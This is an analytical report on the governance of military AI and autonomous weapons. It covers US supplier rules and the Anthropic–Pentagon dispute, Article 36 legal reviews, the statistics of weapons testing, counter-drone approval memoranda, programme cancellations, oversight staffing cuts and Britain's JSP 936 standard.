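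NSPM-11 set terms for all suppliers four months later. Under the White House policy, companies must not be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, and must also end those companies' work as subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to the White House. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, interprets the policy as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

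The published wording fits a model's trained refusals better than it fits contract clauses. A model that its makers have trained to refuse certain requests prevents use at the moment when somebody needs it. A clause forbidding a use does not disable the system, and a company might have to go to court to enforce it.

The Pentagon's best argument here is that elected leaders and the officers under their command, not companies, answer for how the country fights. A commander who has planned an operation around software cannot have it reject a command halfway through because the supplier defines "autonomous" differently. If several suppliers each set their own limits, a kill chain assembled from their products would follow the strictest limit, and perhaps nobody would know beforehand which one that was.

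Anthropic's best argument is that a maker knows where its product fails. An engine manufacturer can refuse to certify an engine for a certain speed without usurping military command, and a language model that cannot reliably tell a soldier from a farmer has the same kind of limit. The company also could not simply rely on the Pentagon's rules, because the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and by June the whole directive was due for a rewrite whose content nobody outside the Pentagon knew.

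The Pentagon's argument is strong against a supplier that could cut off a system in wartime, but much weaker against a limit that both sides know before they sign, since the department can buy from somebody else. Michael said that giving up Anthropic's models was not hard, so it is difficult to see why the company's terms threatened national security. Anthropic's refusal also probably did little to keep language models out of weapons, because the Pentagon had other suppliers.

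## Legal review and testing of weapons before use

The senior officials who review an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 decide whether it fits Pentagon policy. Government lawyers separately check whether anyone can lawfully use a new weapon before troops receive it. Much of their evidence comes from test results. This legal review is especially important for defences against drones, because the directive exempts many of these defences from the senior officials' review.

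### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds the state. This duty applies to states that buy weapons as well as those that build them. As the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* explains, a state must complete the review before it deploys the weapon.

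The state has to consider only the weapon's normal, expected use, so a rifle is not illegal just because a soldier could murder a civilian with it.

Article 36 does not set a review procedure or require states to publish the results, and researchers know of few states that comply. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12 to 15 of the Protocol's 174 parties that were known to have a way of reviewing weapons, according to IMI (2015), a German anti-militarist research group. Vincent Boulanin, a SIPRI researcher, has put the number at fewer than 20. These figures are old, and some states may review weapons without saying so.

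The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. The country is bound by other treaties, such as the bans on chemical weapons and on lasers designed to blind, and by customary rules against indiscriminate weapons. A review can show that a weapon would break these rules before the Pentagon has bought thousands of them and trained troops to use them.

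Some diplomats and lawyers argue that customary law obliges every state to review its weapons, as the campaign group Article 36 (2016) reports. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) also addresses this question. Such an obligation would make little practical difference to the United States, which already reviews its weapons, but it would matter for another non-party to Additional Protocol I that does not.

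### A review step by step

*SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes how nine states, including the United States and Britain, review weapons, based on the governments' own answers to a questionnaire. The states' procedures differ, but the main steps are similar.

Suppose an air force wants to protect a base from small drones. A radar detects an object and software classifies it. If the software labels the object hostile, a small interceptor drone takes off and rams it, unless an operator objects within ten seconds.

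The review begins when the developers tell the lawyers how the interceptor does its damage, what it is meant to hit, where troops will use it and who will operate it. The best time to do this is while the design is still on paper, because adding an abort button then costs little.

The lawyers next look for a specific ban. No treaty forbids ramming a drone. If the air force chose a laser instead, the lawyers would check that its designers did not intend it to blind people permanently.

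The lawyers then apply the general rules. A weapon must not by its nature cause superfluous injury, which is hardly an issue for an interceptor that hits machines. It must also not be indiscriminate, that is, impossible to direct at a specific military objective. To judge that, the lawyers need test results from engineers showing how often the software misidentifies a police helicopter or a child's toy as a hostile drone.

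Finally, the lawyers approve the weapon, reject it, ask for more evidence or approve it with conditions. They might allow the interceptor only within two kilometres of the base, or only when no crewed aircraft is near. Such conditions protect people only if the crew learns them through manuals, training and rules of engagement.

### Which part is the weapon?

Networks cause the same problem for legal review as they do under the directive. Lawyers who reviewed the radar, the software and the interceptor separately might find nothing wrong with any of them, even though the three together can attack a helicopter.

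The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews advises states to assess a weapon together with the way their forces will use it, including doctrine and operating procedures. For the base, that means reviewing the radar, software, interceptor and ten-second rule as one system. To keep the review manageable, the lawyers could limit it to parts where an error could cause a wrong attack and no independent check would catch the error.

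Decision-support software such as Maven is a harder case because a person is supposed to check its output. US Air Force rules have required legal reviews of cyber capabilities as well as weapons since 2011. The rules define these capabilities largely by their effects, so they cover software that disrupts or destroys an enemy's system but not software that only collects information. Under that approach, a program that only recommends targets would probably not require review.

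On a broader view, choosing targets from a machine's list is itself a method of warfare, so Article 36 covers it. This view is better for software that proposes hundreds of targets a day, because the software's errors can kill as many people as a faulty missile. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on the practice of reviewing cyber weapons to look for criteria for deciding which AI tools should be reviewed.

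A review of Maven might have revealed the misunderstanding over who checks the age of the data, though it could not have corrected the database entry for the school in Minab.

### When does an update need a new review?

The ICRC's guide also calls for a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function. This works well for a missile that gets a bigger warhead, but less well for image-recognition software, whose function stays the same after an update even though its results may change.

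A software update can lower a weapon's overall error rate and still make the weapon more dangerous. Suppose the old version mislabels 30 of 1,000 recorded objects, all 30 of them birds, and the new version mislabels only 20, three of which are helicopters. The new version makes a third fewer errors, but it is worse for the people the review is meant to protect.

Lawyers, like the directive's senior officials, cannot review every version from the beginning. They could instead agree on limits with the testers in advance. The developers would run each new version on the same recordings, and the lawyers would review it again if it made any new kind of dangerous mistake, or if the air force wanted to use it on new targets or in new terrain. This arrangement does not work for software that keeps learning during use, because nobody has tested the version that makes the next decision. The simplest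 remedy is to stop the learning before deployment and release any improvements as updates.

SIPRI (2015) stresses that reviewing and testing weapons takes complex test procedures, technical skill and money. It recommends that states cooperate and share information about their reviews. States will probably share procedures more readily than results, because an enemy who learned which objects confuse an interceptor could copy them.

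### Reviewing the crew along with the machine

The interceptor's lawfulness may depend on its operator noticing mistakes within ten seconds. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* argues that the rules on attacks impose duties on people, not on weapons. On this view, a weapons review establishes that troops can use the interceptor lawfully, and the commander is responsible for making sure they do.

That is legally correct, but it could let a reviewer approve a weapon on the assumption that its operators are always alert. The Patriot crews of 2003 showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. The ICRC's advice to examine a weapon together with its method of use leads to a more demanding test, in which real crews operate the real system while testers feed in wrong labels without telling them.

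Suppose the crew stops 95 of 100 wrong attacks when one object appears each minute, but only 40 when ten appear. The lawyers could approve the system on condition that each operator handles no more than one object a minute and that the system holds fire when more arrive. If a commander later halves the night shift, the approval no longer covers how the base uses the system, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

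The ICRC doubts that existing law, including the duty to review weapons, is enough. The ICRC (2026) wants new binding rules and warns that constraints on where and against which targets forces use autonomous weapons are loosening. Passing a review under such constraints does not show that a weapon is safe without them.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Even a perfect test record leaves room for failure. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time, independently of its other attempts. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent:

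(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 per cent. A system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300.

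| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005%, or one in 20,000 |

The last row is roughly the rate per sortie at which Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. To show beforehand that the rate was no higher, testers would have needed about 60,000 failure-free trials with friendly aircraft, more than the coalition's 41,000 sorties in the war. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and testers then need about 474 trials in total to bring it back to 1 per cent.

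Whether a 1 per cent limit is good enough depends on how many harmless objects the system encounters. If 200 pass the base each day, a system at that limit would label an average of two of them hostile.

The trials must also test how often the interceptor would attack a harmless object. Hitting 300 hostile drones out of 300 would not show this.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 30 a day for ten days, and the result depends entirely on the day's weather, they have ten independent trials instead of 300, and the bound is about 26 per cent.

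It also assumes that test conditions match the conditions of use. Trials in a desert put no statistical limit on failures in a city, where radar signals bounce off buildings and there are more birds, balloons and police helicopters. Engineers may have good reasons to expect similar results, but these come from their knowledge of the system, not from the 300 trials.

Decoys make the bound even less reliable, because an opponent chooses them to make the system fail. An enemy who finds a weakness that would appear by chance once in a thousand attempts can exploit it in every attempt.

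After a software update, the earlier trials are evidence about a version that is no longer in use. Developers can replay recordings of those trials through the new version, which is cheap and catches many faults. But the recordings cannot show how a pilot or an enemy would have reacted if the software had made a different decision, so testers still need some live trials.

### The counter-drone memorandum

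In September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to approve anti-drone weapons much faster. Unauthorised drones had been appearing over American bases more often, and he called small uncrewed systems "the defining threat of our time". He complained that slow, disconnected procedures, carried out one after another, delayed approvals and put troops at risk, according to Kommersant's Russian report *Глава Пентагона поручил ускорить внедрение в армию систем борьбы с БПЛА*.

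The DoD Inspector General (2026) found more than 20 Pentagon documents on the use of counter-drone systems in the United States and its territories, and some of their requirements contradicted one another. A base commander who cannot tell which rule applies may leave a useful defence unused.

According to the Pentagon's announcement of the memorandum, reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information and share it with other parts of the department. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must use relevant earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions. They should grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval if tests support a finding of low or manageable risk.

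Under the memorandum, delay counts as an operational risk, and ExecutiveGov reports that commanders should weigh it alongside the risk of using the system. Anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's lead body for counter-drone work. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the task force will also keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments for safety reviews.

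Hegseth's memorandum does not change the rules for using counter-drone systems, including the federal law that allows the military to act against drones threatening certain sites. It also does not authorise breaking the law or compromising the safety of the public or troops.

A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, kept the main instructions. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The September version had given a role to a deputy general counsel for the office that manages uncrewed systems, and said this lawyer would help coordinate a fielding review. The corrected copy removed both the role and that statement. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

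The Pentagon did not explain the correction, which may be purely administrative. Deleting the sentence does not abolish fielding reviews. But legal reviews now pass through a task force whose job includes removing delays, so it matters whether the task force's legal adviser can send back an inadequate review.

### What ten days leave time for

Ten days is long enough to review a familiar weapon. A lawyer can read the description, check the treaties, compare the system with one a colleague has already approved, and study the test reports. If a second service wants the same net-firing gun for the same purpose, another six months of review would add little.

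Sharing data can strengthen the evidence. If two services each complete 150 trials without a failure, each can put an upper bound of 2 per cent on the failure rate, and combining their trials lowers that bound to 1 per cent. This works only when both tested the same version in the conditions where troops will use it. Task Force 401 adopted standard testing guidelines in March 2026, which should make results easier to compare.

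Ten days is too short to produce missing test evidence. At 30 trials a day, 300 trials would take all ten days and leave no time for analysis. The ten days start only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so a careful lawyer can refuse to begin the review without adequate tests. But a refusal may be recorded as a delay, and a rejection requires a signed explanation. The Pentagon's announcement mentions no similar duty for an official who approves a system on little evidence. That gives reviewers a reason to accept whatever test results they already have, especially after the cuts to the Pentagon's testing staff.

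It is reasonable to count delay as a risk, since a hostile drone may arrive during the year a base spends waiting for a jammer. But the harm from delay is easier to imagine than the harm from a fault that nobody has looked for. A fair comparison needs an estimate of both, and estimating the harm from a fault requires tests.

Interim approval can be a good compromise if its conditions reflect what the tests have left unknown. After 30 trials without an error, with an upper bound of 10 per cent on the error rate, a commander might use the interceptor at a remote desert base for 90 days, with an operator approving every launch. If the crew records each mistake, this period also produces evidence. Reusing the approval at other commands without its conditions is dangerous, and five such approvals may be mistaken for independent checks even when they all rest on the same 30 trials.

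ExecutiveGov reports that systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. That makes sense for a microphone that alerts a guard. But if the same microphone is networked with an automatic gun to direct its fire, the microphone's errors can make the gun fire at the wrong target, and the review of the gun should cover those errors.

Some of the worst risks at American bases also fall outside the law of war. A jammer used against drones can disrupt the communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners (DefenseScoop, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, 2026). Under an agreement that five departments announced in November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict the airspace around them. This adds a useful second check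 by people with different expertise, but the departments did not publish the agreement.

An incident in Texas shows why that check matters. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column, recounts that in February 2026 border officers at Fort Bliss fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon at metallic party balloons, which they mistook for drug cartels' drones. Nobody had coordinated the test with the FAA, which temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Even if a lawyer had found the laser lawful and it had hit every real drone in testing, that would not have shown whether its operators could tell a drone from a balloon.

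## American programme cancellations and staff cuts

Funding can change what a person decides about a weapon release even if the rules stay the same, because human approval requires operators and radio links, and weapons tests require engineers and time on a range. If an army cancels a weapon, its plan for controlling that weapon ends too. If it buys drones faster than it trains operators, each operator has to handle more of them. If it spends less on radios, the drones have to finish attacks alone. If it cuts the staff who oversee testing, it may never find out whether an operator can stop an attack in time. All of these effects are plausible, but the American record supports some much better than others.

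### Three plans for uncrewed weapons

Future Combat Systems, which the US Army began developing in 2003, was a family of crewed vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and missiles connected by one network. By 2009 its estimated cost was about $160 billion. One of the robots was to accompany the infantry, armed with a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. It would drive partly by itself, but the Army planned for a soldier to control its weapons.

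Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he wanted to cancel the crewed vehicles, and the Pentagon ended the whole programme that June. The designers had counted on better information to make up for thinner armour, and Gates thought this ignored the lessons of close fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also disliked the contract, which gave the government little control over costs. The Army kept some of the robots, drones and sensors for its infantry brigades but soon dropped most of them, including the armed robot, which it cancelled in 2011.

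The Army abandoned its next crewed vehicle in 2014 and is now developing another, the XM30. It wants AI sensors on the XM30 to detect and track enemy drones so that soldiers can react faster, according to a summary of an American audit in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (*Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*). Under the earlier plan, a soldier would have fired a robot's gun from a distance, whereas the XM30's crew would respond to a machine's warning. But Gates made his decision 17 years ago, so it is hard to credit it with this change.

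The Navy's strike drone programme grew out of the X-47B, an experimental jet that landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013. The X-47B flew itself under an operator's supervision and never released a weapon. The Navy wanted its successor to combine surveillance with attack, and planned for a person to authorise any strike. After years of argument over whether the aircraft should mainly scout or bomb, the Pentagon turned it into a tanker in February 2016. Navy fighters were spending roughly a fifth to a third of their sorties refuelling other fighters, and a tanker would be simpler to build. The resulting MQ-25 Stingray is unarmed. Because it frees fighters for combat, the decision shifted some future weapon releases from drone operators back to pilots in cockpits.

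The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle was a ground robot meant to scout and fight ahead of crewed vehicles. In a trial in Colorado in 2020, a driver and a gunner controlled each robot by radio from inside a modified armoured vehicle. The Army wanted a soldier to decide on every shot, and hoped better software would later let one soldier handle several robots. The Army cancelled the programme in May 2025. Its leaders still liked the idea but objected to paying about $3 million for a robot that an $800 drone could destroy.

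The Army then looked for cheaper robots. In October 2026 its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review. The summary of his order does not specify who would approve a shot.

Officials attributed these three decisions to armour, refuelling, price and contract terms. None was meant to strengthen or weaken human control, although the tanker decision did remove a weapon from a planned uncrewed aircraft, an effect that is well documented. The two Army cancellations ended plans to keep a soldier in the loop, but troops had never used the robots in combat, so there was no established practice to lose. The European fighter programme FCAS had no established practice to lose either, because it ended before anyone could flight-test its rules for human control.

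Cancellation can also be good for human control, because it delays a weapon until the software or the rules improve. A Navy strike drone built on its original schedule would have relied on the image recognition of the 2010s. But during the delay, pilots keep flying dangerous missions that a drone might have taken over.

### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within two years to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while experts thought faster data processing and communication between machines would reduce people to supervisors, especially if the military used drones in swarms.

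According to press reports, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones rather than thousands by its August 2025 deadline, too few to force the change that the experts predicted. The Pentagon passed the work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports that that group's budget was $226 million in 2026 and that the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for it in fiscal year 2027. That is about 240 times as much, and nearly 4 per cent of the proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget. But it is only a request, and it covers remotely operated systems as well as autonomous ones. The total does not show how much would go on weapons that choose their own targets, or on the operators, radios and tests that would keep people in control of them.

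The organisation has grown along with the budget request. In mid-2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth put uncrewed systems under a single manager, whose office took over the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Defense Innovation Unit and Task Force 401, the counter-drone body through which the new 10-day legal reviews pass (Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026)). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. Earlier that year he had told Congress only of a "sub-unified" command, which would fall under an existing one.

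The new command does not exist yet. Owen West, who directed the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who developed uncrewed systems, lead Project Agincourt, a one-year effort that is supposed to prepare it. According to National Law Review, the president can create the command and then notify Congress, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. But in a memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent.

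### Does good performance include human control?

Under Project Agincourt, systems will compete for money based on their results. In a letter of 19 October quoted by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that contests, exercises and combat results would determine "which systems scale, and which are cut". They also promised not to declare any system ready on paper.

Neither the published parts of that letter nor the command's mission statement, which Vincent quotes, includes human control among the measures. The mission statement stresses scale, low cost and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the weapons used cost the United States. Directive 3000.09 still requires human judgment for every weapon in the competition, but a weapon that meets this minimum standard can still lose funding to a rival that requires less human involvement.

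Suppose two drones attack vehicles in the same exercise. One needs an operator's approval before every attack and loses some targets while it waits. The other attacks unless the operator stops it.

| | Asks first | Attacks unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles hit | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong vehicles hit | 1 | 6 |
| Score at one point per enemy vehicle | 70 | 80 |
| Score if each wrong vehicle costs five points | 65 | 50 |

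The second drone wins if the judges count only enemy vehicles, but the first wins if they deduct more than two points for each mistake. The judges' choice of penalty therefore helps determine which form of control is funded, even if they never discuss human control.

Supporters of the new approach have a good case against paper approvals. Soldiers exercising in mud and under jamming will find faults that no document reveals, and a drone that hits its own side will soon be rejected. Combat is less likely to reveal mistaken attacks on civilians, because a drone that has lost its video link sends back no picture of what it hit, and nobody might visit the site afterwards. Exercises could fill this gap if the judges added civilian vehicles, jammed the video link, and recorded how many mistaken attacks the operator stopped.

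National Law Review reports that a joint task force for autonomous warfare is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate committee's defence bill proposes a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. Tests run by users are likely to be realistic and quick, but a command under orders to expand the use of drones has a reason to overlook bad results, so an independent office would still need to check the results.

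### One operator for twenty drones

The more drones the military buys, the harder it is to have enough people to watch them. The figures below are illustrative, not a Pentagon plan, and assume the military keeps 1,000 drones in the air around the clock.

| | One operator per drone | One operator per twenty drones |
|---|---|---|
| Operators on duty | 1,000 | 50 |
| Operators for three eight-hour shifts | 3,000 | 150 |
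| Operators if each works 40 hours a week | 4,200 | 210 |
| Requests to each operator, if every drone finds one target an hour | One an hour | One every three minutes |

Assigning twenty drones to each operator instead of one saves 2,850 operators over three shifts. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, that is about $430 million, less than 1 per cent of the $54.6 billion request, so cost alone is a weak reason for the higher ratio in a fleet of this size. Recruiting and training the operators would probably be harder than paying them. With 100,000 drones in the air, one operator per drone would require 300,000 people over three shifts, more than any military could spare.

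If an operator takes two minutes to check a target, twenty requests an hour take up 40 minutes, or 67 per cent of the operator's time. That is just below the 70 per cent at which performance started to suffer in Cummings and Guerlain's study of missile operators, and it leaves little time to watch the drones. If each drone finds two targets an hour, each hour's requests take 80 minutes to check.

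The military could have 50 operators at a time supervise the 1,000 drones while other staff judge the targets. A thousand requests an hour at two minutes each would take about 33 hours of work, or 48 people if each is busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. Three shifts would need 144 approvers and 150 operators. The total of 294 is about a tenth of the original 3,000, and a person would still approve every attack. This works only if the requests arrive fairly evenly. In a large battle, hundreds might come within a minute, and commanders would have to choose between letting targets escape and letting drones attack without approval.

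The Robotic Combat Vehicle trials are evidence of this pressure, since each robot took up two soldiers and the Army wanted fewer. They do not show that the Army would have let the robots fire by themselves, because better driving software could have replaced the driver and left the gunner in place.

### The price of a protected link

A person can approve or stop an attack only if the message gets through. A protected data link uses encryption, rapid frequency changes or a narrow beam to make it harder for an enemy to read or jam. Such a link adds little to the price of a large aircraft, but it can cost more than the rest of a cheap drone.

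Suppose a drone costs $10,000 and a protected link another $20,000. With $30 million, an army can buy 1,000 drones with the link or 3,000 without it. If half of the linked drones hit a target under jamming, the army gets 500 hits. If only a quarter of the unlinked drones do, because their software is worse than a human at finding targets, it still gets 750. A buyer who looks only at cost per hit would leave out the link and lose the chance to recall an attack.

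However, the link need not carry continuous video. If each of 1,000 drones sends video at 2 megabits a second, the network must carry 2 gigabits a second. If each drone instead sends one 200-kilobyte picture an hour, when it needs approval, the average load falls to about 0.44 megabits a second, some 4,500 times less. Short messages are also easier to protect, because the radio can use more time or bandwidth for each bit. But a single picture would not show a child walking into view a few seconds later, so the operator should be able to ask for a short video when in doubt.

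There seems to be no public record of the Pentagon removing a weapon's communications link to save money. There is a financial incentive to do so, as the price of Russia's Molniya drone rose steeply once it had a satellite link and better optics. But commanders also want drones that work without a link because links can be jammed, and would probably want them even if protected links were free.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

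Poor test results have led the United States to cancel some weapons. In the early 1980s the US Army was developing the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun with a computer that ranked targets from radar data. At a demonstration in 1982 it reportedly swung its guns towards the reviewing stand. Later tests showed that it was little better than the weapons it was meant to replace, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985. The Army kept developing a missile from Future Combat Systems after the main programme ended, but the missile missed in four of six test shots in early 2010 and the Army cancelled it that year.

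Congress created an independent office, DOT&E, in 1983 to oversee operational testing across the services. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its 126 civilian posts, 106 of which were filled, to 30. He expected the change to save $300 million a year and said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The saving is about 0.5 per cent of the funding he wants for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

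The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Staff who assess individual weapons reported that they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt to a support contract interrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but limited how deeply and widely the testing office could check weapons.

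The office had 173 weapons on its list in May 2025, and 90 came off it after the order. Some had been cancelled or merged with other programmes, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. If no weapons were added, the average rose from 1.6 weapons per filled post to 2.8 per remaining post. These averages are only a rough guide to workload, because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* adds that contractor support ended within seven days and that staffing later partly recovered.

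The staff warned that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops, and feared that the services would use a fast purchasing route to avoid some tests. These are predictions by people whose own office had shrunk, and neither account names a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have found. The services still carry out their own tests. But Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare among the fields in which the office lost expertise. This loss bears directly on human control because those specialists would know whether a test had jammed a drone's link hard enough to show what happens to its operator's veto.

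### Fewer people to protect civilians

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, then set up a centre and posted specialists to its commands. Their work included identifying civilian sites and learning from past mistakes. *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, an article on the advocacy news site Common Dreams, reports that Hegseth has overseen the dismantling of such efforts but gives no staff numbers.

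The article quotes Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, who calls a sole focus on "maximum lethality" incompatible with protecting civilians. She is right if "sole" means that planners give no weight to anything else. But lethality and protection often both require correct information about the target, because without it a missile may hit a school instead of the naval base planners wanted to destroy.

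The weakened civilian-protection teams did not review the school in Minab before the strike, which is the closest thing to a documented effect of these cuts. The cuts removed a chance to catch the mistake, but it is only an inference that a review would have saved the school.

### Three people for responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. A small division gives advice and training on it, but does not approve weapons. The division got permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The published figures do not establish that the seven vacancies were job losses.

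GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI at about the same time. That is 126 for each person in the division, or about 38 if all ten positions were filled. The services and agencies that build the systems do most of the work, so the division's staff would not have to examine each one. But a working council meant to help those builders share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

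GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Argumenty i Fakty describes several projects from the report, including target recognition for uncrewed naval craft and a system called CHAOS that would let air and sea drones from different makers work together. Another project would use AI agents to help small Marine units make decisions when they lose contact with their commanders.

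All ten organisations had taken at least one step to set up governance, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's output, and the other three did not know. Six had identified risks in operational use. Finding risks can be a sign of careful work, so the four that had found none may deserve a closer look than the six that did. Four officials also told GAO that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in an article carried by KJZZ that these principles come from a memo and are not a binding instruction.

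The survey cannot show how the vacancies affected these projects. GAO chose the ten cases and warned against generalising from them. It also collected the answers between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put more emphasis on speed. Officials' wish for more access to people who knew the guidelines is better evidence that understaffing had an effect.

The January strategy also redefined "responsible" AI, which, according to GAO, should now use models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications. Hegseth said the same month that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about software that schedules repairs, where a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it. But an error in software that recognises targets can lead to an attack on the wrong target, which cannot be undone.

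GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, and GAO set no deadline.

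## Britain's drone swarm trial and delayed investment plan

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person can supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating limits beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. Britain does not sort weapons into categories as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does.

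The ministry also states that Britain has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop any. It uses the term for weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement, so the statement does not rule out weapons that choose their own targets. A munition like Harpy, whose operator sets the area, the time and the type of radar, could therefore comply with British policy, although it counts as autonomous under American policy. The ministry judges case by case whether such limits are enough.

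### The rules in JSP 936

In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence turned this policy into instructions for its staff, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936. The document adopts the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", which people are to exercise through involvement suited to the context. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight". That phrase is weaker, because a person can oversee a weapon without controlling it.

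Under JSP 936, a project team must state where people are involved in each intended use of a system and who is responsible for it. If the use changes, the team must re-examine the human role. It must also constrain the system's behaviour, for instance by place, time or function. When software advises an operator, the team should identify other sources of information, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked.

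The level of approval depends on the project's ethical risk. Projects with critical or severe risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Those with major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and the service or organisation running the project handles the rest. AI in weapons merits "special attention", but a weapon project goes to the senior civil servant or ministers only if its risk is rated critical or severe.

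The team rates the risk that remains when all safeguards work as intended. This is the weak point, because if the main safeguard is an operator who checks every target, the team can reach a low rating by assuming that the operator checks well. The UK Ministry of Defence also describes much of JSP 936 as an "aiming point" and says that teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

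### The Digital Targeting Web

These rules will matter most for the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network to connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" across the armed forces. Sensors find targets and effectors hit them. The deciders could be officers working with or without recommendations from software.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allocates £1.8 billion to the web over the four financial years to 2029/30, and another £5.5 billion to the networks and computing it runs on. The ministry plans to spend at least £17 billion more on both between 2030 and 2035, when it expects the web to reach full capability.

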